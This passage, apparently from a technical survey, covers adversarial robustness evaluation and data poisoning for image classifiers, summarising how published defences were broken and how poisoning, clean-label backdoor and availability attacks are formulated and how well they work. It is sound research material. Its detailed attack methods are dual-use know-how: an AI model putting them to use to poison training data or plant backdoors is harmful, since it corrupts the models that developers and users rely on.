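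2. A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack. Someone with full access can run every black-box attack too, so their best result can't be worse. The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on images transferred from another network. Their own figures showed that the white-box attack was missing errors.
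3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success. If each pixel may change by half its range, the attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and on ten equally common classes no classifier can then beat 10%.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If blind guessing hits a harmful region, an attack with useful gradients should have found it.
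5. A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate. The larger set contains every perturbation in the smaller one, so success can't fall, and a flat curve suggests that the attack isn't using the extra room.

The third and fifth checks take little extra work, since they only require rerunning the same attack with a different ε. They also work outside image classification. Fox and colleagues' tests of vision-language models failed both checks.

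### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied their repairs to nine papers accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They chose those that argued for white-box robustness without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on broken gradients:

| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into strings of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
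| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, sometimes also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbouring images | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing | 9% |
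| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | Vanishing | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They used the threat model from each defence's paper, so their success did not come from allowing larger changes. The rows cover three datasets and two norms, so they don't rank the defences.

Several developers had considered a stronger attack and ruled it out. Random resizing kept 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small, fixed set of random patterns, and its developers dismissed attacking many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did so with EOT and brought accuracy to zero, even though they counted a success only when the network was wrong ten times out of ten. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy, and its developers thought its cleaning loop was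 too hard to differentiate, but BPDA can attack the defense without differentiating the loop. Activation pruning had been tested only with a single gradient step, using one sample of the randomness.

The attack needed no repair to evade detection by local intrinsic dimensionality. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples that were made on the original classifier without accounting for the detector. Its developers had not intended it as a defence, though they had argued that it was hard to evade.

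Against Defense-GAN, an attack using a change of variables would defeat a perfect version of the defence but often fails against the real one. The defence's generator turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Athalye and colleagues searched over z and found generated digits that were close to a real one but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would leave such pictures unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%. The real version uses gradient descent to search for the nearest generated digit, and the imprecision of this search often spoils the perturbation. A second attack, with BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

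The other two papers used adversarial training, and attacks did not disprove their claims. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The second method, which trained one network on perturbed images generated with another, kept only 15% accuracy at half that budget, but its developers had claimed only slightly more.

Adding a gradient-breaking defence to adversarial training did not improve robustness and could reduce it. PixelDefend with adversarial training was no better than adversarial training alone. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from the reported 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The training had used a weak attack designed for the encoded images, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

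### Robustness in the wrong norm

A network can mask its gradients under one norm but not another. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on ℓ∞ perturbations and reported that it also resisted ℓ2 perturbations, with a median ℓ2 size of more than 5 needed to fool it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the released network in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* and showed that this result did not hold.

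In one test of a defended network, the Boundary Attack found perturbations with a median ℓ2 length of 1.4, against 4.8 for an iterative gradient attack. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original, checking only the predicted label. At a budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 88% under the gradient attack and 37% under the Boundary Attack. An ordinary network's median under all attacks combined was 1.1, so the defended network's ℓ2 robustness was only slightly better, if at all.

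When Schott and colleagues counted changed pixels instead, a median of four was enough to fool the adversarially trained network, compared with nine for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks held up, at 88% for a budget of 0.3.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the gradient masking to brightness thresholds in the network's first layer. These filters output zero for pixel values up to about 0.3 and increase only above that. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above the threshold, so the zero gradient correctly indicates that changing the pixel has no effect. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can raise nine black pixels by 0.5 each, well past the threshold. But the gradient at black is still zero, so PGD has no signal that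 this would help.

Including the other norms in training did not solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels). The network learned the same thresholds and appeared to resist all three attacks, but gradient-free attacks lowered its accuracy to 52%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also found that gradient-free attacks could defeat MNIST networks trained on several norms.

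The weights that minimise the loss under PGD may be ones that make PGD fail, which seriously qualifies the case for PGD training. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone did seem robust to that norm, even though the ℓ∞ network had reached a lower training loss on the same attacks by masking its gradients.

Such results may be more likely on MNIST. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found attacks harder to optimise there than on CIFAR-10, probably because its images lie so close to the limits of the valid pixel range. A gradient-free attack is therefore worth running on MNIST even when PGD appears to have converged.

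### When a defence passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence didn't depend on broken gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample.

Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network and learns the noise's strength during training. Its developers reported that it showed none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that report without repeating the checks. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise in the weights, and attacked it at 4/255 with ten steps of PGD from five starts. Noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 samples of the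 noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without any noise. Every other version they tried also fell below its noise-free baseline, including a transformer on all 1,000 classes, where the differences were only one or two points.

The checklist probably misses this case because a noisy gradient still points in roughly the right direction. PGD can then beat a single-step attack, random guessing and transferred images while still being much weaker than it could be. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but accept that this may still miss some cases.

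Some papers run only some of the checks on the full list. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) proposed a form of adversarial training that reuses perturbed images from earlier epochs. To rule out masking, they raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000, which lowered accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, and the number of starts from one to 20, which lowered it to 51.82%. They concluded that the attack was at full strength.

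The small drops show only that this particular attack had converged. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy was 52.97% under 40-step PGD with five starts and 49.79% under AutoAttack. An established training method in the same comparison had a nearly equal gap, so the gap doesn't indicate gradient masking. But it does mean that PGD's accuracy estimate can level off about three points too high even on a network with usable gradients.

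A recent randomised classifier by Habibi and colleagues gave mixed signs. Its accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100, as expected if the attack is working. But transferred images lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which is a warning that the white-box attack may have failed.

Without self-supervised pretraining, one of its two main ingredients, the method scored 64.98% under the white-box attack and 67.05% on transferred images, which is the expected order. Pretraining added 11.65 points under the white-box attack but only 3.54 on transferred images, so some of the apparent improvement may come from gradients that are harder for the attack to use. Finding out how much would require a stronger attack on the full classifier.

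Habibi and colleagues compare their score with those of purification defences, which add noise to an image, remove the noise with a generative model, and then classify the result. They quote 71.29% for a 2022 method and 70.47% from a 2023 paper, without re-testing either. Purification uses the same idea as PixelDefend, and it combines randomness with a long loop of denoising steps. An attack has to average over the noise and get a usable gradient through the loop, and failing at either would inflate the defence's score.

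### Watching the attack as it runs

A tester can also record what happens between the attack's first and last steps. Durgule did this for three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, one trained normally and two trained adversarially at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, described earlier, that ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies under PGD at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

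The similarity between the curves is unsurprising because they come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the same networks had similar accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%.

Durgule also measured the cosine between the gradients at successive steps. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust network, trained at 0.2, although the abstract describes the two networks' patterns as similar. A tester therefore can't take consistent gradients as a sign of robustness, or inconsistent ones as a sign of masking.

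Durgule found the step at which the label first changed to be the most informative measure. Most images changed label after one step on the ordinary network. On the network adversarially trained at 0.1, the changes were spread over the run, and on the one trained at 0.2, many images kept their label to the end. Part of this pattern follows by definition, because the share of images that survive every step is the accuracy under that attack. About 85% and 89% of the images that the two adversarially trained networks classified correctly when clean survived PGD at 0.1, so the timing of label changes adds information about only a small minority.

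Durgule did not include a network with known gradient masking, so the study does not show whether these records would reveal it. The records can at least show the most basic failures, such as a gradient that is exactly zero or a loss that never rises.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Athalye and colleagues think anyone who proposes a defence must attempt one. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack for the new version. Otherwise they are doing something like tuning a model on its test data.

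Athalye and colleagues also argue against limiting the attacker's computation, for example to a few thousand steps. If breaking one network takes a second and breaking another takes ten, the second network is slower to attack but no more robust. They say the threat model should at least allow the attacker to know the network's architecture and training method and to query it.

Schott and colleagues designed an attack on their own MNIST defence, which trains a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. Classifying an image involves a search within each model, so an attacker can't compute gradients in the usual way. Their attack finds the most likely wrong digit, takes the best reconstruction of the image from that digit's model, and moves the image 1% of the way towards it. It repeats this until the label changes, then shrinks the perturbation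 as far as it can.

The custom attack needed a median ℓ2 perturbation of 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.4 for an attack with numerically estimated gradients. Taking the best attack for each image lowered the median to 2.3. The custom attack was designed with knowledge of the defence but was not the strongest, so a developer who had run only that attack would have overstated the defence's robustness.

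Schott and colleagues also calculated a lower bound for each image, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction, provided that the search inside each model finds its true optimum. The bound averaged 0.69. If an attack fails within the bound, the image is robust at that distance. Between the bound and the smallest perturbation known to change the prediction, nobody knows whether the image is robust or the attacks have missed a smaller perturbation that works.

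## Poisoning as an optimisation problem, and poisons aimed at chosen predictions

A poisoner, like an evasion attacker, wants the best perturbation within a fixed limit, so projected gradient steps still apply. But finding out exactly what a network will learn from an altered image requires training the network on it, so the gradient for each step takes far more computation.

### The two-level problem

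Suppose a training set contains N labelled images (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the poisoner may add a perturbation δᵢ to some of them. In targeted poisoning, the poisoner wants the trained network to give a chosen test image, x′, a chosen wrong label, y′. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as two nested problems:

minimise over δ: L(θ*(δ), x′, y′)

where θ*(δ) minimises over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

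Each δᵢ must have an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε, and is zero for images the poisoner doesn't control. The first line is the poisoner's problem, called the outer problem, and the second is the inner problem, which is the victim's ordinary training. In availability poisoning, the poisoner instead maximises the average loss on a set of clean images.

The perturbations affect the outer loss only through the trained weights, so the chain rule gives

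gradient with respect to δ = (dθ*/dδ)ᵀ · ∇θ L(θ*, x′, y′)

One backward pass computes the last factor. The other factor, dθ*/dδ, describes how each trained weight would change if one pixel of one training image became slightly brighter. Training produces the final weights through a long series of updates, each of which depends on the ones before, so an exact calculation has to work back through all of them. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, put the number of updates at about 100,000 for their CIFAR-10 networks. Each step on the poisons also makes the trained weights out of date, so the poisoner has to retrain the network before taking the next step.

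Even a perfect solution for one training run might fail on another, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random.

### A case with an exact answer

Suppose a learner outputs the mean of ten numbers, all of them zero. A poisoner wants the output to be near 1 and may shift each of three chosen numbers by at most 0.2. The outer loss is (θ − 1)², where θ is the learner's output. Each number contributes a tenth of the mean, so dθ*/dδ is 0.1, and the gradient for each chosen number is 0.2(θ − 1). With a step size of 0.5, projected gradient descent goes as follows:

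| Step | Shift of each chosen number | Output | Outer loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.941 | −0.194 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.885 | −0.188 |
| 3 | 0.291, clipped to 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.884 | −0.188 |

Further steps change nothing, because each time the gradient pushes the numbers up, the projection returns them to 0.2. Three poisoned numbers move the output to 0.06, and ten would move it to 0.2. A poisoner here can move the output by at most the budget multiplied by the poisoned share of the data, so even someone who controls every number cannot bring it close to 1.

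Deep networks have no such simple upper bound, so researchers have to measure experimentally how much damage a given budget and share of poisoned data can do.

### Exact gradients and influence functions

The mean has an explicit formula. Many simple models don't, but their trained weights satisfy a condition that is nearly as useful, namely that the gradient of the training loss is zero. If a training point moves slightly, the weights must move in a way that keeps the gradient at zero. Differentiating this condition gives

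dθ*/dδ = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇θ L_train)/∂δ

where L_train is the training loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. For the mean, the training loss is ½Σ(θ − xᵢ − δᵢ)². H is then 10, and the gradient changes by −1 for each unit of δᵢ, so the formula gives 0.1 again.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applies the same reasoning to a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Only the training points on or inside the margin determine the boundary. The gradient is valid only while the same points stay on the margin and the same points stay inside it, so the attack takes small steps and updates the classifier after each one.

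In their experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, one added point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training sets had only 100 images, and the attacker knew all of them. The added digit was also mislabelled, which caused some of the errors even before the attack changed its pixels. As the attack progressed, a 7 labelled "1" came to look more like a 1.

Inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, and storing it takes memory proportional to the square. For a small convolutional network with 450,000 weights, H has about 200 billion entries, which would fill roughly 800 gigabytes. Deep networks also usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so the condition behind the formula doesn't hold exactly.

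Influence functions use the same inverse to estimate how much each training example matters to a prediction. As *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) sets out, if example i receives a little extra weight w in the training loss, the trained weights change at the rate

dθ*/dw = −H⁻¹ · ∇θ L(θ*, xᵢ, yᵢ)

An influence function estimates how a small change to a training image would change the trained model's parameters. Multiplying this estimate by the gradient of a test image's loss predicts how that loss will change. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang turned this diagnostic tool into an attack in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). By perturbing two training images for each test image, they changed the predictions on 77% of 591 test images, and by perturbing ten, they changed all but one.

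They made H manageable by freezing a trained network's earlier layers and retraining only the last, so their result gives little evidence of how the attack would affect a victim who trains every layer.

### Working backwards through training

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, removed the need for an exact optimum by replacing θ* with the weights the learner reaches after T steps of gradient descent. They then worked backwards through those steps, adding up the poison's effect on each. T was between 60 and 200 in their main experiments.

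Storing the weights from every step would take a lot of memory, so the method recomputes them by undoing the updates one at a time. If an update subtracted a multiple of the gradient, the backward pass adds that multiple back. The published algorithm computes that gradient at the later weights, so it recovers the earlier weights only approximately. The method then uses the outer gradient to take an ordinary projected step on the poison.

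This worked well on simple models. In tests on logistic regression with 1,000 MNIST digits, poison that made up less than 6% of the data nearly doubled the error rate. A second attack, designed to make the model classify 8s as 3s, raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50% with less than 4% poison.

Adding ten poisoned digits to 1,000 clean ones hardly raised a convolutional network's error rate. The same attack raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but they tested only three digits, five splits of the data and about 1% poison. Later attacks showed that deep networks were more vulnerable to poisoning than this result suggested. The poisons began as mislabelled digits, so this was not a clean-label attack.

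### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) avoided the two-level problem by attacking transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained on a large dataset and retrains only its last layer for a new task. The earlier layers don't change, so an attacker who knows them can predict the last layer's inputs.

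Let f(x) be the features of an image x, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The attacker chooses a target image t, such as a fish, and a correctly labelled base image b, such as a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term gives the poison the features of the fish, while the second keeps it looking like the dog, so a person labels it "dog". When the developer retrains the last layer, the decision boundary moves so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the unaltered picture of the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

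The larger β is, the more strongly each step pulls the pixels back towards the base image. Suppose a gradient step moves a pixel from its base value of 100 to 110, and the product of β and the step size is 0.25. The method then pulls the pixel back to (110 + 0.25 × 100)/1.25 = 108. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a fixed limit, clipping every pixel to within 2 of its original value on the 0–255 scale after each step. That version is PGD with the raw gradient instead of its sign.

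Both versions succeeded every time against an Inception v3 network whose last layer was retrained to tell dogs from fish. The main experiment targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, with one poison among 1,801 training images. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. Influence functions had achieved a 57% success rate on the same task. The perfect score is partly due to the easy setting, since the last layer's 2,048 weights were more than enough to fit every training image, including the poison.

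A single poison failed when the victim retrained all the layers, because the earlier layers learned features that separated the poison from the target, which undid the collision. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended 30% of the target into each. On CIFAR-10, this made the network classify a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The blending makes much larger changes than the usual budgets allow. For example, a pixel that is 100 in the base image and 200 in the target becomes 130, a change of 30, whereas the common limit is 8.

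The victim in that experiment still started from pretrained weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) used several surrogate networks at once to attack victims whose feature layers the attacker doesn't know. People later used feature collision against image generators to protect pictures. But when a victim trains a classifier from random weights, the attack has no fixed features to collide with, and Huang and colleagues got a success rate of 0% when they tried it.

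### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison returned to the two-level problem but used a much shorter stretch of training. From a surrogate's current weights, the attacker takes two ordinary training steps on data that include the poisons, computes the outer loss at the new weights, and differentiates through only those two steps.

This can be enough to find the right direction. Suppose the learner in the mean example starts at 0 and moves halfway to the current mean at each training step. After two steps it has covered three-quarters of the distance, so the two-step gradient starts at −0.15 instead of −0.2, which is a quarter too small but gives the same sign step.

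Poisons made with a single surrogate work on its current weights but fail on newly trained networks. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the outer loss over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. After every update to the poisons, each surrogate trained for one more epoch, and those that reached the last stage restarted from new random weights. The attack made 60 updates, projecting the poisons back within the perturbation budget after each one. The budget allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, plus a small shift in colours.

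MetaPoison was the first attack with correctly labelled images to work reliably on deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 500 images, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the network and the pair of classes. Most of the drop in success came as the poisoned share fell from 1% to 0.1%. Poisons made on one network architecture often worked on others, but those made on a VGG13 did much worse on a ResNet20 than those made on a ResNet20 did on a VGG13.

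The attacker optimises the outer loss directly, so they can change the attack by changing that loss. In one variation, the poisons came from the same class as the target and pushed it out of that class. With 10% of the data poisoned, the victim models misclassified the target bird in every trial and the target aeroplane in 95% of trials.

Geiping and colleagues estimated that one MetaPoison attack requires about as much computation as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, and that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor.

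### Matching a gradient

A network that trained on the target image with the wrong label would soon learn that label. The attacker can't add such an image, but can perturb other images so that they push the weights in the same direction. This is the idea behind gradient matching, the method in *Witches' Brew*. The attacker keeps the weights of one trained surrogate fixed and minimises

B(δ) = 1 − cos( ∇θ L(θ, x′, y′), Σᵢ ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) )

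where the sum runs over the poisoned images, all of which correctly carry the label y′. If the network had two weights and the gradients were (3, 4) for the mislabelled target and (4, 3) for the poisons, the cosine would be 24/25 and B would be 0.04. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, which varies greatly during training.

Each step needs the gradient of B with respect to the pixels. B contains gradients with respect to the weights, so the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. This takes far less computation than differentiating through several training steps, and it involves only the poisoned images. The attacker updates the perturbations using the sign of the Adam optimiser's step, then projects them back into the budget. Geiping and colleagues ran 250 steps from each of eight random starts and kept the poisons with the lowest B.

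They also proved that if the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned throughout training and the victim's steps are small enough, ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. The attack enforces alignment only at the surrogate's weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. In a CIFAR-10 run, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

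Random crops and flips during the victim's training can make a poison's perturbation less effective. When neither the attacker nor the victim used them, gradient matching succeeded in every CIFAR-10 trial. When only the victim used them, success fell to 32.5%. When the attacker also applied them while making the poisons, success rose to 91.25%.

Geiping and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. They ran the two feature-based objectives inside their own attack procedure. Bullseye is a later method related to feature collision.

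| Method | Six-layer network, budget 32 | ResNet-18, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Feature collision does better on the shallow network than its earlier 0%, though with a budget of 32 instead of the usual 8. MetaPoison does worse than in its own paper, where it reached 72% on a ResNet20 with a smaller pixel budget. That paper left random crops and flips off by default, which may explain part of the difference. Everyone who wrote *MetaPoison* also worked on *Witches' Brew*, so the settings were probably not chosen to put MetaPoison at a disadvantage.

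A poison's success also depends on the choice of surrogate. In a separate CIFAR-10 benchmark with a budget of 8, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on new ResNet-18 networks but in only 8% on VGG11. Using six surrogates of three designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training set at a budget of 8 gave an 80% success rate against newly trained ResNet-18 networks. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The poisoned fraction comes to about 640 images, all from one class. An average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images, so the attacker would need to control about half the pictures of one kind of object.

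Training with differential privacy, which limits the effect of each example on the weights, reduced the attack's success rate to below 15% on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 points.

Researchers have since applied gradient matching to models other than image classifiers and for purposes other than sabotage. For availability poisoning, Fowl and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with an ordinary PGD attack in 2021.

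### Backdoors with correct labels

Feature collision and gradient matching each prepare the model for particular test images, whereas a backdoor trigger is meant to work on any image.

In the original backdoor attack of 2017, the attacker added a small pattern to assorted pictures and gave them all the same label, such as "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that such pictures are fairly easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ranked a larger training set by that classifier's loss, and inspected the 300 images with the highest loss, which included about 20 of the 100 mislabelled poisons.

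Adding the trigger pattern only to real bird images keeps every label correct, but the attack then hardly works. The network can already recognise the birds without the trigger, so training does little to link the trigger to the label. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

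They solved this by making the birds harder for a network to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they ran 100 steps of PGD against an adversarially trained surrogate to raise the loss on the true label. They limited the ℓ2 norm of the change to 300 on the 0–255 scale, or about 5.4 per colour value if spread evenly. People still see a bird, but the trigger is now easier for the network to learn. With 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack exceeded 50% success for half of the classes. Accuracy on images without the trigger didn't noticeably fall.

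Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the network's loss on the poisoned training images with the trigger removed. The loss stayed high throughout training, although it was low when the trigger was present. The network had learned to rely on the trigger to classify those images.

Experiments with random noise supported the same explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisoned images instead of PGD perturbations made the trigger easier to learn, but heavy noise weakened the attack. When noise hides almost everything except the trigger, a weak link between trigger and label may be enough to classify the image, but that link can't override the features in a clear picture of a horse. PGD perturbations leave misleading features in the image, so the network has to learn a stronger link.

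When the trigger was fainter, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough, but 300 were. In the benchmark that Geiping and colleagues used, this kind of backdoor succeeded in at most 2% of trials, even though a larger share of the data (1%) was poisoned. The two tests used different set-ups, and the large gap in their results suggests that the success rate depends heavily on details of the trigger and the training.

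### Poisons that imitate malicious gradients

In some systems, many participants train one model together by computing gradients on their own data and sending them in. A malicious participant can ruin the model by sending any list of numbers in place of a gradient. An attacker who can only contribute images has less freedom, because an image usually has far fewer values than a network has weights. Most of the lists that a malicious participant could send are therefore not the gradient of any image.

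Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much damage images can still do. At each training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient and searches for images whose gradients come close to it, clipping the pixels to the valid range. The search resembles gradient matching, except that the target gradient doesn't come from a mislabelled picture. In the most effective version, the target is the average gradient of clean images minus, for each weight, a multiple of the standard deviation.

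When 1% of each batch was poisoned, training on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent diverged in three of four runs. A defence that discards unusual gradients let through over 90% of these poisons at poisoning rates of 1% to 10%, but it removed nearly all the poisons designed simply to reverse the direction of training.

Against the Adam optimiser, the attack only slowed training. With 20% poison, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1%, and the network took 22 epochs to reach it instead of four. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute this to Adam's rescaling of the gradient, which prevents sudden divergence. Sending the malicious gradients directly reduced accuracy to about 10% with either optimiser, so the restriction to images limits the attacker.

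The attacker in these experiments could see the current weights and supply new poisons at every step, which Bouaziz and colleagues call impractical for now. The poisons had to be valid images but didn't have to resemble real ones, and the attack was weaker when they did. The result is best read as a worst case for training data with a small poisoned share, and it doesn't apply to someone who publishes altered pictures once. Poisoning of language models' training text mostly uses no gradients, because a poisoner can write the passages directly.

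### Harm that stays hidden during validation

Developers can usually detect availability poisoning by testing the model on clean data. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents an attack meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary images while making the model much more sensitive to small changes in them.

The attack does this by increasing the curvature of the loss around each training image. Suppose two models both have zero loss and zero gradient at an image, but the second derivative of the loss along some direction is 2 for one and 200 for the other. A test on unchanged images wouldn't distinguish them, but moving the image by 0.1 in that direction raises the first model's loss by about 0.01 and the second's by about 1.

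He and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over θ and δ: L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x + δ, y) − Q(θ, x + δ, y)

where Q is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian, taken here with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The attack alternates between two stages. It trains a surrogate on both clean and poisoned images, then holds the weights fixed and adjusts the perturbations to keep the loss low and increase Q. Computing the full Hessian took about eight seconds for CIFAR-10 images, so they used its product with a single vector instead, which took about 0.008 seconds.

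The second stage does not account for how a victim's weights will respond to the new perturbations. The objective doesn't ensure that another network will inherit the high curvature, so the evidence for the attack is experimental. He et al. made the perturbations on a VGG16 network and trained several other architectures on the poisoned data. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 had 72% accuracy with or without poisoning. Poisoning reduced the average change needed to fool it, measured with the DeepFool attack, from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

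On CIFAR-10, poisoning at a budget of 3/255 had a more visible effect. Each entry in this table gives accuracy without and with poisoning:

| Network | Clean images | Under PGD | With Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 71% → 21% | 80% → 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% → 76% | 65% → 32% | 60% → 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% → 73% | 63% → 37% | 63% → 37% |

A developer who knows what VGG16 normally scores on CIFAR-10 would notice a drop of 14 points. With a new dataset, the developer might have no such reference and could attribute the lower accuracy to difficult images.

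An ordinary CIFAR-10 network usually has almost no accuracy left under PGD at 8/255, so a clean VGG16 that keeps 71% must have faced a much weaker attack. A full-strength attack would probably defeat both the clean and the poisoned network. The poisoning adds harm by making the network vulnerable to smaller disturbances that an ordinary network would tolerate, including random noise.

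## Adversarial examples used as training data

Fowl and colleagues avoided the two-level problem by using PGD to perturb every training image against a normally trained network and keeping the true labels. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

### Making the poisons

The poisoner first trains a surrogate on clean data and then fixes its weights, θ*. The untargeted attack solves

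maximise over δ: Σᵢ L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

with every δᵢ inside the ℓ∞ budget. This is the sum of ordinary evasion attacks on the training images. The two-level problem instead measures the future victim's loss on clean images, and maximising one of these quantities doesn't guarantee a high value of the other. The case for the method is therefore experimental.

The class-targeted version solves

minimise over δ: Σᵢ L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ))

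where g gives each class a wrong target class, and no two classes share a target. Fowl and colleagues numbered the classes and added three. On CIFAR-10 this turns aeroplanes into cats, cats into frogs and frogs into trucks, as far as the surrogate is concerned, and the numbering wraps around at the end. A perturbed aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane to people and keeps the label "aeroplane".

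Each image gets 250 PGD steps. As in gradient matching, the attack applies random changes such as crops and flips to the images while computing gradients. For CIFAR-10, each random start takes about as much computation as 250 epochs of ordinary training. Making one set of poisons, including training the surrogate, typically took six hours on four graphics processors. DeepConfuse, an earlier method that trains a second network to generate the perturbations, needs five to seven days on one processor for simple datasets.

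Because the surrogate never changes, the perturbation for one image doesn't depend on the other images. A social media company could perturb each picture as a user uploads it, without first collecting a full dataset.

### How far accuracy falls

Fowl and colleagues made poisons on a ResNet-18 and trained several kinds of network on them from random weights. These are the accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

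| Training images | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 92.24% | 94.90% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 52.97% | 42.91% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 28.49% | 20.90% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 10.98% | 7.16% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 7.03% | 6.22% |

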